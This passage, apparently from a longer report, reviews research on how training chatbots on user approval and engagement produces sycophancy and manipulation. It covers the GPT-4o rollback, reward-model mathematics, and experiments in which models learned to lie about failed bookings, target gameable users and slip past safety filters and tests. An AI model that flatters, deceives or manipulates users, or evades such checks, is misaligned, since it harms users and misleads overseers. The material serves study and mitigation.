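In Chai's tests, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Chai could have missed this under its usual procedure, because it first tested each reward model for about 12 hours and ran a month-long test only on those that set a new record for conversation length. Meta's seven-day tests could likewise have favored versions that were less popular after a month.

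Users can also return to a chatbot without enjoying it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times on six companion apps, including Chai. In 37 percent of cases the chatbot answered with a manipulative message, such as a guilt trip or a hint at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. The six apps did not include Meta's characters, but the extra messages would look like success under a measure such as messages sent.

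A one-week test can miss changes in how engaging users find a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta had started from. The researchers had made some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. If the gap shrank at a steady rate, only about a fifth of that decline would have happened by the end of the first week.

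Over the same month, participants grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and the conversations did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. People may therefore keep using a chatbot they enjoy less and less, which could still look like success in a longer engagement test.

The evidence over a full year is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a similar product, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained heavier use was associated with slightly lower well-being and less time spent with other people in person. But people who already had less company may have been more likely to turn to chatbots, and most of the original participants didn't answer the second survey.

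Meta could test this more directly by keeping a small random group on an old version for a year, then surveying both groups about their lives as well as counting their messages. It has run year-long tests on other products. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes one in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Their use dropped and recovered slowly, but after a year they were using Facebook more than before. A seven-day test would not have revealed this increase.

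## How user approval trains models to agree

In Meta's data, flattery earned high scores partly because users tended to give their ratings while saying goodbye. A more direct reason to expect flattery from a model trained on approval is that people often like being agreed with.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic model may confirm a false claim, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a business plan that will probably fail. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who built the ELEPHANT test, also count excessive protection of a person's self-image as sycophancy. A model can flatter someone this way without stating anything false, for example when they ask whether it was fine to skip a friend's wedding for a concert.

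### Courtesy, justified agreement and personalization

Agreeing with the user is often correct. If a user says that 0.999… equals 1, the model should agree. If a user points out a real mistake, "You're right, I apologize" is a good reply, but the same words are sycophantic if the model's first answer was correct.

Courtesy affects how a model says something. A model can express sympathy to someone who has just lost their job and still point out that the dates on their CV overlap. Leaving out the overlap to spare their feelings would be sycophancy. Personalization is harder to judge. A user who prefers short answers should get them, but a user whose profile mentions distrust of vaccines should not get a vaguer answer about vaccine safety than anyone else.

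*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Under this definition, a grader has to decide whether the user's claim is valid before judging the answer. A simpler check is to ask the model the same question twice, with the user taking the opposite side the second time. A change in the model's verdict is probably sycophancy, while a change in tone alone is politeness. This check misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's position, such as praising everybody's poems equally.

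The argument that user approval makes models sycophantic has four premises:

1. People who rate answers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy.
2. Reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.
3. Training a policy against such a reward model makes agreement more common.
4. Users approve of the more agreeable model, so their reactions don't stop its release.

### What raters prefer

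Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five gave more positive comments on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often gave it up, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user attributed a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath, assistants that could identify the true author often repeated the error.

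To see whether ratings could cause models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of that choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

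Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
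| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters chose agreeable answers when the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, as users of a live product do, and favored agreement most clearly when they had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim.

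This fits the conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that bias will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings are a riskier training signal than independent annotators' ratings. The three collections also differ in their models, instructions and topics, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

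Independent raters also sometimes prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a person with a mistaken belief. One answer agreed persuasively, and the other explained the error. The crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognize.

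### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues gave similar pairs of responses to the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored persuasive agreement above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a bias toward agreement than it seems, because one of the brief corrections was just "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," and the reward model may have been giving higher scores to answers that included an explanation.

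When the correction came with reasons, the reward model usually scored it higher than the agreeing answer. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible, so ordinary flattery would probably score higher less often.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

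### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training against a reward model increases sycophancy. In the RLHF objective described earlier, with its KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

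Now take a request that contains a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers and C the average over answers that correct the user. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(A − C) / (pA + (1 − p)C).

Every other term is positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when A is greater than C. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, so training then has little agreement to amplify.

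Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure flu, and the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training then raises the rate of agreement above 20 percent, and raises it further when β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is smaller.

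| Raters who prefer agreement | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |

A mild preference among raters can thus become almost universal behavior in the model. The second row shows that the same process nearly eliminates sycophancy if raters mildly prefer the truth.

Average rewards can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for reward. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5. Under weak optimization (β = 10), the share of answers that agree falls from 20 to 19 percent. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), it rises from 20 to 59 percent, because training concentrates on the few charming answers. A company could therefore see sycophancy fall in a trial with weak optimization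 and rise in a full training run that optimizes harder.

The formula describes ideal training with unlimited data, but an experiment supports its main prediction. Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average, and less common on the rest.

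Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose among an earlier model's answers made that model less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to bias its comments toward their opinions.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can also become sycophantic before anyone rates its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Tülu 3, for example, sided with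 users' stated opinions 72 percent of the time after pretraining, 85 percent after fine-tuning and 92 percent after preference training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Every pretrained model already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards. Every model with further training gave in to objections more often than the pretrained model it came from.

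Yao and colleagues also show why studies disagree. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence exceeds its original answer's lead. If a suggestion adds 1 to the wrong answer's log-odds, a model whose correct answer leads by 0.5 will switch, but one whose correct answer leads by 2 will not, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Further training makes models more certain, so counting changed answers can hide how strongly users influence them.

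These findings weaken the claim that approval is the main source of sycophancy. They apply less to live products, because the open models were not retrained on their own users' reactions. Fine-tuning can also pass the effects of approval from one model to the next when developers use earlier assistants' answers as training examples.

### Why users keep approving

Experiments directly support the last premise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when an AI takes their side in a personal conflict. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the version published in *Science*. Across about 2,000 stories in which most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer, 11 models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

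In experiments with 2,405 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. On one exploratory measure, 50 percent of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the other group. They still trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. A company that asked them which model they preferred would have picked the one that made them less likely to repair the relationship.

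### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a live product is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to *Personality and Persuasion*, GPT-4o was already growing more sycophantic before the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each combining many small changes that the company had tested separately.

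The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

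OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can add up. Suppose, in a made-up case, that the combined rewards favor correcting a user over agreeing by 0.5 points, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.2 points toward agreement. Correction still earns more reward after any one change, but after all three, agreement leads by 0.1 points.

OpenAI tested the combined model too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and OpenAI decided to launch the model because the A/B test did too. Some expert testers had worried about the model's tone and style.

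The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

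Later reporting suggests a commercial motive. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI does look at usage in its A/B tests, but in its own accounts it does not give return rates as a reason for the launch. If people are more eager to return to an AI that takes their side, as Cheng and colleagues found, the update would have done well on return rates for much the same reason it did well on thumbs-up ratings.

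The episode is strong evidence that users' approval can fail to catch sycophancy before a release. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Remedies

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. A sycophancy test would have addressed the gap in April, when OpenAI had concerns from testers but no sycophancy score to weigh against the A/B result.

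OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This helps if people tire of flattery, but people who place more trust in a sycophantic model may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

**Changing the reward.** Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If A is greater than C, the penalty is

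λ = β · log(A / C),

and otherwise it is zero. In the antibiotics example with raters who mildly prefer agreement, λ is 0.41 at every β and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20 percent. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues prove that this one changes the trained policy least, as measured by KL divergence.

The penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, so the initial 20 percent remains. It also requires software that can identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them. A model could exploit that software's mistakes, for instance by hinting at agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not test this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy.

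In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) replace human ratings with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards an answer for being more common than respondents expected. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time it also predicts how all the answers will split.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. The model answers ten times, and each time it also predicts how the ten answers will split. Six answers are "false" and four are "true", but every prediction was 60 percent "true" and 40 percent "false". Because "false" is more common than predicted, it scores log(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, while "true" scores about −0.41. Training then makes "false" more likely. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

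On the researchers' own benchmark, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. These results were comparable to those of two methods that need the correct answers, though this method took much more computing. It trains a model to give answers that match what it has already learned, so it can't be relied on to correct errors in what the model learned. The results also have little bearing on flattery, where there is often no true or false answer.

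Models can still learn to agree with users when AI judges replace human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For supportiveness, Claude told the judge to reward answers that "validate their views". The researchers then chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on scores from judges that emphasized one of those values or its opposite. Emphasizing the value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

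Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, by filtering pretraining and fine-tuning data. In all three model families they studied, the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were fine-tuning datasets. After the GPT-4o rollback, experts had similarly told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require changing how companies develop and train models.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can also make models worse at revising their answers when they have good reason to. If a test counts only how often a model gives in to false objections, a model that never changes an answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also keep a wrong answer when a user pointed out a real bug. A good test therefore also includes valid objections.

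### Scores on current tests

Newer models are generally less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the differences between them are large. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published a broader comparison of 14 models, the newest from early 2026. They tested the models on 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing, so the results don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models near the low end. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent from users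 who seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average sycophancy rate by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the particular user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that personalization's effect on a model's independence depended on the model's role. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test that gives it no memory of the user and do worse in a product that remembers its users.

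Testing is spreading beyond the companies that build the models. Sina's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has tested large models for sycophancy.

### The case for keeping user feedback

A company that ignored users' reactions would lose a good way of finding faults. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of the April update, and the company recognized the problem two days after the rollout, while monitoring user feedback and other signals. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes, such as shifts in tone, that its evaluations miss.

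Ratings can also reduce sycophancy. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave higher scores to the correction on most questions, and on those questions, stronger selection for high scores made answers more truthful. A company that discarded human preferences entirely would lose this pressure toward accuracy along with the pressure toward agreement.

Users complain about faults they notice and dislike, so a low complaint rate is better evidence that code works than that advice is honest.

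A company can use complaints to decide what to test without using approval as the reward. If users report that the model praises bad plans, the company can collect plans with known flaws, check whether each new version points them out, and hold back any version that doesn't. The test result then doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the praise.

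## When approval rewards influence over the user

A sycophantic model wins approval by agreeing with what a user already believes. A model can also win approval by changing what the user believes or wants, or by hiding bad news. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. If 30 percent of users give a thumbs up when the assistant reports the error, and 80 percent do when it claims the flight is booked, training on these ratings makes the false claim more common.

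The model doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each time the model gives an answer y in a context x, training changes the log-probability of that answer in proportion to

r(x, y) − r̄(x),

where r is the reward for the answer and r̄ is the average reward in that context. If the assistant makes the false claim 1 percent of the time, the average is 0.305. The false claim then gets a push of +0.495 each time it occurs, and the honest report gets −0.005. The formula has no term for how an answer earned its reward, so a pleasing lie counts as much as a real booking. Feedback is gameable if a model can improve it in ways like this that don't serve the user. But training can only reinforce what the model tries, so a model that never makes the false claim won't learn to make it.

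### Training on gameable feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training repeatedly on such feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method for single ratings, and began the next round with the updated model.

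They chose four settings in which a model could raise its ratings without helping the user:

| Setting | Why users' ratings were gameable | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users wanted support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | Users couldn't see that the booking had failed | To claim success, talk users out of the trip, or ask for more details as if nothing had happened |
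| Advice | Users who tried something harmful enjoyed it at first and rated later answers higher | To leave out the risks and encourage them to try it |
| Politics | Users liked hearing their own views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model did little of this, although it sometimes encouraged risky choices in the advice setting and already tended to agree about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to hide it. Training had similar effects on three sizes of Gemma 2, another open model, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Some of the behavior also spread between settings. A model trained only on giving advice consistently lied about bookings.

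Some details made the settings harsher than most real products. The booking tool failed every time, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, so an honest model had little to offer. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because harmful choices led to good experiences.

### Targeting a small minority

Every user in these experiments gave feedback that the model could game. In real therapy-like conversations, many people would prefer a hard truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

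A short calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Let q be the probability, given everything in the context, that a user is gameable. Let G be the approval that a harmful answer gains from a gameable user and L the approval it loses with anyone else. The harmful answer earns more on average when

qG > (1 − q)L.

If G and L are equal, q has to exceed 50 percent for harmful answers to gain approval. If the model can't tell users apart, q is 2 percent for everyone, so harmful answers lose approval. If the model can identify the gameable users from context, q is close to 100 percent for them and close to zero for the rest. Approval is then highest when the model treats the two groups differently, however small the gameable group is.

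Targeting gameable users was easy in the main experiment because the context included a profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target users even faster. In another, the profiles and opening messages did not reveal the user's type, so the model had to infer it during the conversation. It gave harmful answers to 75 percent of gameable users and 20 percent of the others.

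But half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes a weak clue much more useful. Suppose a phrase is four times as common among gameable users as among others. If half of all users are gameable, someone who uses the phrase has an 80 percent chance of being gameable. If only 2 percent are, the chance is 7.5 percent. The experiments therefore show models targeting a rare group using obvious clues and a common group using subtle clues, but not a rare group using subtle clues. Chatbots that remember their users could have fairly obvious clues about who is gameable.

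Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded its written reasoning. In one case it wrote that a restaurant owner needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, and the researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations. Still, a company searching the model's reasoning for hostile motives could easily miss the problem.

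### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Standard tests barely detected the change. On the sycophancy tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and a test for toxic language, even models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before training. The model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference. The test questions didn't contain the profiles that triggered the harmful answers.

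Adding safety data to each round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when 75 percent of the data was safety data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on them would have thought the model had become safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

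In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce similar ones. Among the borderline answers that passed, users may have rated the slightly more harmful ones higher, and the model could have learned from those ratings to give more harmful answers. If so, removing every unacceptable example isn't enough, because the ratings of the remaining examples also affect what the model learns.

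### How much simulated users can show

The researchers designed the feedback to be gameable and had language models play the users, so an obvious objection is that they built the result into the experiment. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Their argument requires only a small minority of gameable users, and they give several reasons to expect one: people like validation, judge answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything an agent does, and some may deliberately reward harmful answers.

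They add that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead paid annotators about factual and coding questions. They consider annotators harder to game than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

The reply is convincing that this can happen. How likely it is in a real product depends on things the experiment left out. Users' approval was usually the only reward, whereas companies combine it with other rewards. Each simulated user also rated every answer, while real users rate very few. In a large product, though, 2 percent of users could still supply plenty of ratings.

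The booking result depends least on the simulation, because hardly any user can see a failed tool call. Real users would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but they would give an end-of-conversation rating before they found out.

### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

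Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

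Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. At the rate for severe distortion of beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

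Signs of actual harm were rarer. In around 1 conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in around 1 in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to tell the chatbot what happened.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect which subjects people rate highly.

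In conversations with signs of actual harm, approval fell below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but stayed above it when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company can therefore use ratings to detect messages that users regret sending, but is much less likely to detect a delusion this way, because a user who still believes it has no reason to complain.

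The study does not show that training on approval caused these conversations. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, and they don't know how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may also be quicker to press thumbs up, whatever the answer. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations during the year, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But the rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed.

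One experiment tested part of how training might reinforce users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so this reward model neither strongly reinforced the preference nor counteracted it.

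The conversations also differ from the lies about bookings in being closer to sycophancy than to deception. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and that Claude obliged. The conversations support the claim that some users reward harmful answers, which Williams and colleagues had to assume, but they are not evidence that a deployed model has learned to seek those users out.

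### Preferences that the system can change

A company could try to correct for short-sighted ratings by rewarding the model for how satisfied users are later, as OpenAI said it would after the GPT-4o update. But this fails when the model has changed the person who gives the later rating.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem by letting a person's reward function change over time. In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him believe them. Bob would originally rate each exposure at −100, but as a believer he rates it at +100. The table gives the total reward for exposing him at every step, assuming that doing nothing scores zero.

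| Whose judgment counts | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | 0 | +100 | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 | +1,000 |

If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which the change is permanent. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the original person ever would, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Judging everything by Bob's final view is even worse, because it rewards converting him at once.

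Planning further ahead can also remove an incentive to manipulate users. A system rewarded only for today's clicks will use misleading headlines, but one also rewarded for next month's clicks may not, because such headlines make readers trust the site less. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A user's regret over a message Claude wrote might lower it, but a false belief that the user never questions won't. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce clearly more harmful behavior than training over one or two. Their experiments therefore don't settle whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

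### Incentives hidden by short-sighted training

The opposite approach is to train only on the user's next reaction, so that training doesn't reward a model for influencing the user's later reactions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this can fail too. In the paper, auto-induced distributional shift means that a system changes its own future inputs. A system has an incentive to cause this shift whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to respond to it, and changing the method can reveal it.

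One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A program trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often became common, even though each program was still trained only on its immediate reward. This selection favored cooperators because a program that always cooperates scores 0 per move, while one that always defects scores −0.5.

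In this game, cooperating represents investing in a future where high scores are easier to get. For a chatbot, that could mean making users more dependent or easier to please. Choosing among finished models with an A/B test is a similar kind of selection. Meta's reinforcement learning for its character chatbots scored only the next reply, but a seven-day engagement test helped decide which version Meta released. A version that happened to make users more attached during that week would have had an advantage in the test, even though the training reward didn't measure that effect.

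Selection had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender whose choices could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. It made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed more and the mix of readers changed faster. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from any change it had caused. This worked well in the simple games but not in the recommender. A chatbot company could similarly reassign users among the candidate models regularly during a test, but the recommender result suggests this may not be enough.

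### Rewarding people for coming back

Companies that want a long-term reward often choose retention, meaning whether people return. Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, has built retention into its recommendations. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so they looked for behavior within a session that predicts them. Sessions were longer when people saved images and explored related ones in depth, and people came back sooner after longer sessions. Pinterest now rewards such behavior, and A/B tests showed gains in both engagement and retention.

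The method corrects some short-sightedness. Once the researchers accounted for how many images a person had seen, clicking on many of them changed from a good sign to a bad one. Pinterest also penalizes recommendations that people open and close within a second or so. But the researchers treat returning to Pinterest as long-term value, and they found only a correlation between longer sessions and faster returns.

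That assumption is riskier for a chatbot that gives personal advice. Suppose one chatbot helps a user settle a quarrel with her sister, and she then opens it twice a month. Another keeps confirming her grievances, and she opens it every day to discuss the latest message. The second would score higher on retention. If developers follow Pinterest's method and reward whatever predicts a return, they may reward longer conversations about the quarrel. Some users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as severely dependent consulted Claude before almost every action, and a retention measure would score such heavy use very highly.

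### Optimizing for well-being

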